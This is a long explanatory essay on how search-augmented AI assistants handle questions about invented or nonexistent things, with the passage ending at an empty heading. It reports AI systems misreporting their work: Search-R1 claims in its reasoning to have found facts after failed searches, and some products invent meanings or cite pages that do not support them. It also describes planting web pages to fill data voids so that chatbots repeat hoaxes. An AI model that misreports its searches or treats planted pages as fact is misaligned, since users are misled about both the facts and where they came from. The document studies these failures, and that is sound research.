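Search-R1, the research model that never abstained after an empty list, shows that a model can report findings from a failed search. Its developers trained it to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct one, so it never received a reward for answering "unknown". When the tool returned a message that no reliable results were available, the model searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of the wrong answers that followed, its written reasoning described something it had supposedly found. For example, after four failed searches in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius", which is true in Hamlet but did not come from the searches.

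These statements appeared in the model's reasoning, which users may not see. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) examined final answers instead. It identified errors in 2,155 of 9,163 replies that four open models, most of them small, wrote after receiving a tool's output. In 23.3% of the replies with errors, the main error was a reference to an action or ability that none of the available tools could provide, such as a claim to have retrieved a live price without a tool for doing so. This category also includes offers to do something impossible, such as sending a message, so fewer than 23.3% were false claims about past actions.

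An agent can also continue as if a failed step had worked. In another case from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent had to notify two people about invalid passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson. The click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent sent Mark's message there anyway. A search agent could make the same mistake by treating a failed lookup as confirmation that the festival exists.

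Falsely claiming to have searched is worse than ordinary invention because it gives the user more reason to trust the answer. A careful user might check a festival's founding year if an assistant just gives it as 2009, but has less reason to check it if the assistant says it found the date in a festival directory.

### Links that do not support the answer

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and often get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the summary defined this as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, made up "A swan won't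 prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation for that too.

The meanings were sensible guesses based on the words, but presenting the phrases as existing sayings was fabrication. A summary could have offered the same guesses after noting that the search found no such saying. That would have been fine, and PhantomBench would have counted it as an abstention.

SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes an example that also included a misleading source. The news outlet searched for the meaning of "milk the thunder", and the summary cited an article on strange English phrases. That article explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned "milk the thunder". The search had returned pages, so the result was not technically empty, but the cited page did not support the claim. The link made the answer look checked, and only someone who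 opened it would have found the problem.

In a statement added to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google said that when people make nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited web content available. That describes what a search engine normally does, but it does not explain why the summary failed to say that no page contained the phrase. When SAN repeated its search later, Google highlighted entirely different sources. People mostly shared the searches that went wrong, so these cases show that the failure happened in a widely used product, but not how often.

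## How much an empty search proves

Suppose an assistant searches for the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival and finds no page about it. It could then tell the user any of the following, and each needs different evidence:

- "I found no festival of that name." This describes the search. It is true if a search for the name ran properly and none of the results were about the festival.
- "It probably does not exist." This describes the world. To justify it, the assistant needs a reason to think that the search would have found the festival if there were one.
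- "It does not exist." This needs a record that would certainly list the festival if it were real, or direct evidence that someone made the name up.

Even the weakest statement can mislead if it leaves out what the assistant searched for. For example, the people-search service that Li and colleagues tested failed to recognise "vice_president". Reporting "I found no vice presidents" would have been literally true but would have misled the user.

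### The calculation

Let n be the probability, before the search, that the thing does not exist, and let c be the probability that the search finds it if it does. Assume also that a search never turns up a page about a thing that doesn't exist. An empty result then has two possible causes. Either the thing does not exist, which has probability n, or it exists and the search missed it, which has probability (1 − n)(1 − c). The probability of nonexistence after an empty search is the first cause's share of the total:

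P(does not exist | nothing found) = n / (n + (1 − n)(1 − c))

If n is 0.1 and 1,000 users each ask about a different thing, 100 of those things do not exist and 900 do. If c is 0.95, the search misses 45 of the real things, so 145 searches find nothing. Of those, 100 are for things that do not exist, so the probability that a thing does not exist after an empty search is about 0.69. If c is 0.5, the search misses 450 real things, and the probability falls to 100 in 550, or about 0.18. An assistant that responded to every empty result with "It does not exist" would be wrong 45 times in the first case and 450 times in the second.

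The table gives the result for other values.

| Prior probability of nonexistence (n) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.95 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If there is a 10% chance before the search that the thing does not exist (n = 0.1), an empty result justifies saying "it probably does not exist" only if the search finds more than about 89% of things that do exist (c > 0.89). To be 99% sure, the assistant would need a search that misses only about one real thing in 900.

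Nobody knows n exactly for a given question. It is probably low for most questions like "When did the festival start?", because people who ask that have usually seen the name somewhere. But n is close to 1 in a test made up only of invented names.

Scientific references allow a rough check with real numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in an index built from two large scholarly databases. The first pass matched 95.1% of them, so c was about 0.95. They estimated that by August 2025, 0.39% of references in papers on the preprint server arXiv were invented. With n = 0.0039, the formula gives about 0.07, so roughly 93 of every 100 failed lookups would be for works that exist.

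Many of those failures came from references to non-academic sources or from titles that the software had extracted badly. Correcting for both reduced the unmatched share from 4.9% to 1.54%, and the team then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise above the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used, and still did not label any individual reference as invented.

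Manual checks also suggest that an empty search is weak evidence of fabrication. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined references in computing-education papers and found 239 whose titles matched nothing in the publisher's records or the Semantic Scholar database. They searched manually for these and for 225 others with suspicious author lists, and confirmed 30 fabrications in total. Even if all 30 were among the 239 unmatched titles, only about one in eight of those titles would be a confirmed fabrication. However, their definition of fabrication was strict, so they may have left some uncounted.

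A search can also return a hit for something that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but have entries in Google Scholar, because other papers cite them too.

### What lowers the chance of finding a real thing

The value of c depends as much on the kind of thing being searched for as on the search engine. Organizers of a current public festival want submissions and an audience, which gives them good reasons to put it online, so c may be high. For a student screening that ran once in 1994 under the same name, c would be very low.

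Local subjects lower c because few people write about them. Recent ones lower it because a search engine needs time to find and index new pages. Language also matters, because a search in English for a festival in Osaka can miss every page that gives its name only in Japanese. Jung and Gonen warn that search may be less useful outside English and could make assistants abstain more often on real things, though they did not measure this.

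Private subjects, such as a company's internal software or a person who has never been in the news, may have no public pages. A paywalled page exists, but the search engine may index only its headline. For example, a local newspaper could have reviewed the festival's opening night in an article the assistant cannot read.

Pages also disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to check web addresses that language models cite and separate those that once worked from those that never existed. The archive might also hold the website of a festival that closed in 2012, which an ordinary search would miss.

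### Arguments from silence

Historians face the same problem when a source does not mention an event. They call it an argument from silence to infer from this that the event did not happen. The argument is strong when the writer would have known about the event and had reason to record it, and when the relevant records have survived. Under these conditions, c in the formula is high.

The argument has a poor reputation, partly because it resembles the textbook fallacy of arguing from ignorance ("nobody has proved it, so it is false"). In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) defend some versions of that argument as legitimate reasoning about probabilities and consider the textbook examples weak rather than unsound. *The Argument from Silence, Part 1* also treats the historian's version as reasoning about probabilities, and concludes that whether absence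 of evidence is evidence of absence depends on the case.

If a user asks about the earthquake that destroyed central Melbourne in 2019, finding no reports is almost proof that it did not happen, because thousands of writers would have reported it. Finding no reports of a small film festival, such as Melbourne Screams, proves much less. A guide meant to list every short film festival in Melbourne that year would, if it left out Melbourne Screams, be better evidence than any number of pages on other subjects. Few people publish pages saying that something does not exist or is unknown, so missing mentions are often the only evidence available.

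The case that an event never happened can be stronger when several sources fail to mention it. *The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, which applies this reasoning to a dispute about early Christian history, treats each source's silence as a separate piece of evidence. The argument gets stronger when it would be a strange coincidence for all of the sources to have left the event out.

The same holds for searches, but only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose n is 0.1 and each of two searches has a 0.5 chance of finding a real festival. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of nonexistence rises from 0.18 after one search to 0.31 after two. If the second search instead rewords the first on the same engine and finds only 5% of the real festivals the first one missed, the chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and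 the probability rises only to 0.19.

Rewording the query won't find a festival that has no page in the index. A newspaper archive, a festival directory or a venue's own programme is more useful as a second source because it is likely to have different gaps. But if the assistant misspelled the name in the first query, the same mistake can make all of these searches fail.

### When a missing entry justifies denial

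Some records are complete, and for those a missing entry does justify saying no. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave this reasoning its standard name in database theory, the closed-world assumption. The paper first appeared as a technical report and then, in 1978, as a book chapter. Under this assumption, a system treats a basic fact P(a) as false whenever the database DB does not prove it:

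if DB ⊬ P(a), assume ¬P(a)

Here ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". In Reiter's example, if an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one may conclude that it does not. Under the open-world assumption, by contrast, anything the database does not settle remains unknown.

The choice can change the answer. In another of Reiter's examples, a database lists four teachers and shows that two of them teach a certain student. When a user asks who does not teach the student, a closed-world system returns the other two teachers, while an open-world system returns nobody, because a missing entry does not prove that a teacher doesn't teach the student.

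Closed-world reasoning requires what Reiter calls "total knowledge about the domain". In the formula, this makes c equal to 1, so an empty result makes nonexistence certain for any n above zero. Closed-world reasoning can go wrong when a database contains incomplete facts. If a record states that either film A or film B won a prize, but not which, the database proves neither "A won" nor "B won", so the closed-world rule treats both as false and contradicts the record. Reiter showed that such contradictions cannot arise in a large class of databases, roughly those without "either/or" facts.

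One of the references that Denny and colleagues checked illustrates both assumptions. A paper cited an article called "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education" as part of the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference. The researchers report that they found no record of the title in any online search and that it "certainly does not appear" in those proceedings. They could be certain about the proceedings because a published volume has a complete list of contents. The online search supports only the weaker claim that they found no record, since someone could have circulated an article with that title elsewhere.

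A complete record therefore justifies denial only within its own scope. A cinema's full 2023 programme can show that Melbourne Screams did not take place there that year, but not that it never took place anywhere. A company register can't settle whether the festival existed if its organisers never formed a company. The open web has no defined scope, and nothing requires a festival to have a page, so an assistant should usually treat the web as an open world.

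### What overreach costs

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and two assistants denied that it had happened. *Wired* asked several assistants about it a little before 9 am Eastern time that day, using the free default versions, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which is built around web search, answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

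The evidence was available at the time. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the same mistake. The failure probably did not start with an empty search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly two days later, which suggests that it had not searched the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR explains could have led it to use less computation and rely on old data.

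If an assistant doesn't search, c is 0 and the formula returns n, so the assistant has learned nothing about whether the event happened. Yet Perplexity's wording implied that it had compared the claim with the public record. CJR argues that confident denials like these can persuade users that someone has manipulated them. With a less famous subject, the user might never discover the error. Users may send a link or look elsewhere if the assistant says "I found nothing", but they have little reason to keep looking if it says "it does not exist".

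This kind of mistake can be common in software that checks references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 problematic ones, while RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged 36 sound ones. A flag can mean that details such as the authors' names did not match, so not every wrong flag is a claim that the reference doesn't exist. Badalova and Mayr recommend that a person check each flagged reference before drawing a conclusion.

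### Wording a report of absence

For Melbourne Screams, reasonable guesses might be 0.95 for c and 0.1 for n, which give 0.69. Nonexistence is then more likely than not, but a slightly lower c would bring the result below one half. The assistant should therefore say firmly that the search found nothing, but only tentatively that the festival doesn't exist. If the search finds Jung and Gonen's paper, the assistant can add that the paper lists the name as invented.

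Without that paper, a justified answer to "When did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival start?" could read:

> I searched the web, news sites and Wikipedia for the exact name "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and found no such festival, so I can't give you a starting year. It may not exist, its name may be slightly different, or I may have missed a very small, new or long-finished event. Do you remember where you saw the name, or which venue it was linked to? A festival website or poster could confirm that it exists, and the venue's full programme would show whether it ran there in a particular year.

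## When the search finds a similarly named real thing

A search for the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival is likely to return pages about the similarly named Melbourne Short Film Festival and ACCA's "Screams on Screen" programme. An assistant that has read those pages could answer "When did Melbourne Screams start?" in four ways.

| Outcome | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Correct rejection | I found no festival called Melbourne Screams. The results were about other events, such as the Melbourne Short Film Festival, and nothing connects them to the name you gave. |
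| Flagged alternative | I found no festival of that name. There is a Melbourne Short Film Festival, which started in 2018. Is that the one you mean? |
| Silent substitution | It started in 2018. |
| Merged account | It started in 2018 and put on a horror programme at ACCA in early 2024. |

In a correct rejection, the model reports the absence and also rules out the near match. Silent substitution and the merged account are both forms of conflation. The merged account is harder to check because one real page supports the festival's year and another supports its horror programme, but no page describes the festival in the answer.

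Whether to suggest a near match depends on the subject. A wrong suggestion about a film festival wastes a few seconds of the user's time. But if a user asks what an unknown person went to prison for, suggesting someone with a similar name could do real damage.

### How the wrong year gets into the answer

Silent substitution can happen without any single step looking unreasonable:

1. The shared words push the near match up the results.
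2. The near match's page holds an answer of the right type. The user asked for a starting date, and the page gives one.
3. The question presupposes that a starting date exists, which makes "there isn't one" a less natural reply.

By then the model has been asked for a year and has found a page that gives one. To reject the page, it would have to detect that "Screams" is missing and treat the omission as important. It often isn't, because people misremember names, shorten them and add words. An assistant that overlooks small differences will therefore help many users who mean a real festival, but it will mislead users who ask about an invented one.

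### Several real things with one name

Researchers have mostly studied the extreme case, in which different real things share exactly the same name. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs* from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. They used language models to write 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 correct answers each. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. The answer is 1829 to 1838 for Felix Grundy and 1929 to 1930 for Joseph R. Grundy.

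In the main test, a model received up to five passages, each with its article title and each containing a correct answer. The researchers sorted the replies into five types:

- Complete: gives every answer and says whom or what each one belongs to.
- Partial: does this for only some of the answers.
- Ambiguous: gives one answer without saying which bearer of the name it belongs to.
- Merged: runs several answers together without keeping their owners apart.
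- No answer.

The ambiguous type resembles silent substitution, and the merged type is the same thing as a merged account. The percentages below are for models that saw no sample answers first.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
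| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.5 |

All five models gave merged answers about a fifth of the time. Llama 2 7B, for example, wrote that Senator Grundy served two terms, with the second starting a century before the first. The models had little trouble with individual passages. When they received only one, their replies contained on average 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 39% to 63% when they received several. Showing GPT-4 two sample questions with complete answers helped considerably, raising its share of complete answers to 58.6% and lowering its share of merged ones to 12.8%.

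Merging is most harmful in accounts of people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person and asked models to write a biography for each from five retrieved passages. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, known for American football, died in 1970. Each date is true of one of the men, so a checker that verifies each statement separately will accept both.

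FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, works in that way. It splits a text into a set A of short statements and reports the share that a source C supports:

FS = (1/|A|) Σ 1[a is supported by C]

Chiang and Lee changed the source. Their version, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks a statement a only against the page for its own group, C(a):

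D-FS = (1/|A|) Σ 1[a is supported by C(a)]

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama 2 13B scored 94.8% on the first measure and 78.4% on the second, Tulu 2 13B scored 91.9% and 83.2%, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 98.3% and 92.1%. Each of Llama's biographies seemed to describe one person, but they drew on an average of 1.7 people. ChatGPT usually wrote separate accounts of the people it found, which explains its smaller drop.

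The models also had to cite their passages, but this gives little protection. The usual test of citations checks each sentence separately, so it also misses merging. An assistant could link every sentence of a merged account of Melbourne Screams to a page that supports that sentence.

In December 2025, a Canadian musician's concert was called off after a Google AI Overview attributed another man's criminal record to him. The error mixed up two real people and involved no invented name. Only checking whether the record was his would have exposed it, since the musician and the record both existed.

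A model can also answer about one of several namesakes without mentioning the others. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) wrote 5,152 questions, each about a property that every namesake has, such as the occupation of George Washington. Wikipedia has a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist of that name. Each question has two to eight distinct answers, and a reply must cover them all to count as correct. The researchers tested the models with one passage at a time, then with all the passages together, and then with all the passages plus a notice about the conflict and some worked examples.

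| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with notice and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B (Alibaba) | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B (Alibaba) | 95.5 | 9.9 | 51.9 |

Models score low in the middle column for different reasons. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 replies per model to questions on which the model had not given the full answer for anyone with the name. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99% of its replies, often explaining that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8%, and it often gave one person's answer as if there were no others. Both kinds of reply count as wrong on the test, but GPT-3.5's would be much more useful to someone who asked about an invented name.

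In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made the task more like a web search. Their test set, RAMDocs, has 500 questions, with an average of 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents each. Some valid answers have more supporting documents than others, and some questions come with irrelevant documents or documents in which the researchers inserted a wrong answer. Asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, a model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and discard a false 1998. The best standard system, using Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 32.60 out of 100 for exact matches. The researchers also tried having separate copies of the model read one document each and then debate their answers. This improved on existing methods by up to 11.40 percentage points on AmbigDocs, perhaps partly because each copy at first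 saw facts about only one person or thing with the name.

All four test sets use names shared by several real people or things, which is close to the case of an invented name but not the same. The ideal reply in AmbigDocs lists every Senator Grundy, but no list of real festivals can answer a question about Melbourne Screams. The names in these tests also match exactly, so the model has to use other details to tell them apart. An invented name usually differs from its near match by a word or two, which the model could use to distinguish them. None of the four studies varied how similar the names were, so they can't show how much one differing word helps.

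### When only the wrong passage comes back

If the festival is invented, no search can find a passage about it. Part of *MISLEADQA*, by Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to this situation by giving the model only a passage about a different thing with the same name. One item asks for the 2010 population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, which was 2,091. The passage describes the Adams Township in Coshocton County, which had 790 people. The model chooses from five options, including 2,091, 790 and "Insufficient information".

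The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. If B is the set of those questions, the lure rate is the share on which the model then switches to the wrong bearer's answer, called the lure:

LR = (1/|B|) Σ 1[the model chooses the lure]

For the 192 questions about namesakes, the average lure rate was 73.62%. True passages about the right subject but the wrong time or place misled the same models much less often, at rates between 7.59% and 35.91% depending on the source of the questions. Adding a passage about the right bearer of the name reduced the rate for namesakes to 4.94%. Most of the risk therefore arises when the right passage is missing, as it always is for an invented name.

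The six were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and each contributed only 42 to 73 questions to the figure for namesakes. Across the whole test, OLMo 2 13B chose the lure far more often than the others. Yet even if it had done so on every question about namesakes, the other five would still average about 68%. Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. On a sample of 200 questions of all kinds, the average lure rate fell from 27.67% to 18.39% when the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders.

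The models often failed to see that the passage was about something else, even though every passage stated its own scope. In a separate task on the same 200 questions, they correctly judged 62.42% of the misleading passages to be outside the scope of the question. Recognising the mismatch helped but did not always prevent the error. Gemma 3 12B rejected 194 of the 200 passages in the judging task. It had originally answered the questions for 99 of those rejected passages correctly, but it still chose the lure on 13 of them. An assistant may therefore need to compare names while answering, because it can fail to use a distinction that it draws correctly when asked directly.

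These models could answer correctly from memory, yet most still gave the wrong township's number when a passage contained it. Melbourne Screams is an invented festival, so a model has no remembered year to check against the 2018 on the page. However, the multiple-choice format made the models pick one letter, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of them can do. A current assistant writing freely could explain the mismatch instead of picking a number, so the 73.62% should not be read as a rate for deployed products.

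### Familiar details in the question

People usually give some context when they ask about a festival. A user might write, "I'm finishing a ten-minute horror film and want to enter it in festivals around Melbourne next year. When did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival start?" Most of those words describe real things, so a search that uses them all will find plenty of pages about horror films, submissions and Melbourne's festivals.

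In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect of such details with questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only a copy of the game's wiki frozen at 31 March 2025. The researchers wrote 700 questions that this copy could answer and 300 about things that the wiki added later. Each question follows a short scenario made from old wiki passages. In one scenario, a player rides a horse across the plains and jumps a fence gate, and the question then asks how many armour points copper horse armor gives. The answer is four, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

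Copper horse armor is real, so an assistant that denies it exists is wrong. But the case is much like that of an invented name, because the search finds pages about closely related items, none of them mentions the armor itself, and it probably wasn't in the model's training data. The researchers looked for signs that models had learned the later pages and found none, though some doubt remains for models without a published training cutoff.

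The familiar details affected what the search found. For 71.3% of the 300 questions, the five retrieved passages included at least one that the researchers had used to write the scenario. Such a passage fits the player's situation but has no information about the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenario, all ten models tested with single-shot RAG, which retrieves passages once before the model answers, correctly abstained more often. The researchers removed it from both the search query and the text the model read, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better retrieval and how much from a less distracting question.

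Correct abstention has a stricter meaning here than in PhantomBench. A model must acknowledge that it lacks the information, without claiming that the thing doesn't exist or adding an unsupported answer. The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 combinations.

| How the model gets its passages | Correct abstention, average (%) | Claims that the thing does not exist (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) |
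|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1 | 32.4 | 24.3 |
| One search, five passages | 56.4 | 13.8 | 68.5 |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4 | 17.5 | 69.3 |

Related passages thus did more good than harm overall. Five passages about other kinds of horse armor at least show a model what the evidence covers, and correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of the 40 combinations. Letting a model ask for more passages undid part of this gain. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed.

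In one example, after a single search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the old wiki. After further searches, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Each extra round gives a model more near matches to choose from, and perhaps more reason to think that one must be relevant. Thakur and colleagues caution that their comparison cannot isolate the cause. In the multi-round version, the model also had to judge whether its passages were sufficient to answer, which may itself have encouraged an answer.

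The researchers also tried combining two common search improvements, rewriting the query and using a second model to put the most relevant passages first. With both added, all 12 models they tested abstained less often when they should have. These tools find passages that match the question more closely, but the best match for a missing item is always something else.

Correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with one search. Neither model size nor release date reliably predicted the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored high partly because it declined often, attempting only 78.7% of the answerable questions. With reasoning on, it attempted 96.0%, and its correct abstention fell to 73.7%. The test covers a single game's wiki, which is tidier than the web, and the rates would probably differ for festivals or people.

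### False claims in answers that decline

An answer can decline the question and still give the user a false fact. Jung and Gonen read 64 closed-book abstentions by hand and found false claims about related things in 11 of them (17.2%). With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. For example, an answer might say that there is no record of Melbourne Screams, an invented festival, but wrongly add that the real Melbourne Short Film Festival started in 2011. PhantomBench would count this answer as an abstention because it gives no date for the invented festival.

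Search could reduce such errors, because the model can take the real festival's date from its page. But search also gives the model more related things to mention, which could lead to more errors. The hand check covered only answers written without search, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

The question about copper horse armor shows how hard these answers are to score. With retrieval and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 32B replied that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so would give zero points, then added that golden horse armor gives seven. The reply clearly presents golden horse armor as a different item, and it would probably count as an abstention under PhantomBench's broad definition. Thakur and colleagues reject it because the model had no evidence for the denial. People find this boundary difficult too. The automatic judge in their study agreed with the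 majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 replies, and most of the disagreements were over replies that first admitted not knowing and then denied that the thing existed.

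## When pages describe the invented thing as real

A careful model can compare names to avoid confusing a similarly named festival with the one the user asked about. This check fails if someone publishes a web page about Melbourne Screams itself, with a founding year of 2009 and a list of past winners. A search for the exact phrase finds the page, which would probably pass even a similarity threshold that discards every real festival. Because the name matches, the page looks like the right one, and a model that would have answered "I don't know that festival" from memory now has a source for the false founding year.

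### Data voids

One page can have this much influence because it has almost no competition. A page about an invented festival only has to get into the search engine's index, without having to outrank thousands of others as a new page about the weather would. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void", which *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

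People exploited these gaps before assistants existed. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls reading online forums in 2016 where people discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms few others used. Search engines at the time never indicated that there was too little information on a subject, because their designers built them to return something.

Data & Society, the research institute that published the work, distinguishes several types of void. In one, manipulators invent a term, publish pages that use it, and then spread the term so that people who look it up find those pages. Another opens when news breaks and closes when legitimate reports arrive. A void around an invented festival may never close, because reporters have no reason to write about the festival unless the hoax becomes news.

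NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tracked how ten leading chatbots handled false news claims as the chatbots gained web access. According to The Decoder, they declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and repeated the false claim 18% of the time. A year later they never declined, and they repeated the false claim 35% of the time. The rest of the answers corrected the claim, and their share rose from 51% to 65%. Search may not explain the whole change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that companies had also made their chatbots less likely to decline. NewsGuard's tests also include leading questions and prompts that imitate someone trying to spread the claim, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false answers.

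### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. The condition supposedly came from too much screen time. She says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she mentioned the word in a few blogs and uploaded preprints, papers posted before peer review.

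She left many clues. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The text includes the words "this entire paper is made up".

Chatbots began describing the condition as real within weeks, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare". On the same day, Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". Perplexity said it affected one in 90,000 people, and ChatGPT told users which symptoms to look for.

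Using the name made a large difference. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots started with conjunctivitis and allergies. They reached bixonimania only after she ruled out other causes and mentioned screens. A data void would produce this pattern, since many pages discussed red eyelids but hardly any used the word "bixonimania".

Researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the hoax preprints in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made language models treat it as better established. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal later retracted the article, and Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the preprints are no longer online.

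### Retrieved or remembered?

Osmanovic Thunström mainly blames training data. She points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet, and neither she nor NDTV shows which of these sources any of the four systems used.

The timing suggests that at least the earliest answers came from web search, because companies usually need months to train and release a model. Perplexity is also built around web search. Asking each model the same question with search switched off would have helped settle this, since a model that still described bixonimania must have learned about it in training.

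Removing the preprints from a search index stops a search tool from finding them there, but it does not correct any error a model has already learned by training on them.

The chatbots' answers changed after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. Google told reporters that the earlier results came from a previous model. Newer models may judge sources better, but a search for the word now finds many articles that describe the hoax. A model that only repeats its search results would give the right answer today, so the change is weak evidence of better judgement.

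### An invented hot-dog contest

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain describes a test in which training data is very unlikely to have played a part. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Some of the other journalists on the list had agreed to appear, and he made up the rest.

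Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Germain took 20 minutes to write an article falsely presenting himself as a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, but this one case doesn't show whether Claude recognised a weak source or never found the page. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, so Germain had chosen a subject with almost no competition.

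Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. But another of his inventions still worked when he discussed the test on *Scientific American*'s podcast. He had written about traffic police supposedly famous for hula-hooping. The host searched for them during the recording, and an AI Overview described "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland" and "Officer Maria 'The Spinner' Rodriguez" of Miami, neither of whom exists. This is useful anecdotal evidence that the same failure occurs with invented people, since PhantomBench contains few or none.

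Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at *Business Insider*, tried to fool an assistant into giving her Germain's title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris. The assistant kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was probably because his claim appeared on more pages, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a hoax can strengthen it when a search system weighs how often a claim appears and ignores whether it is presented as true.

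### Events that never happened

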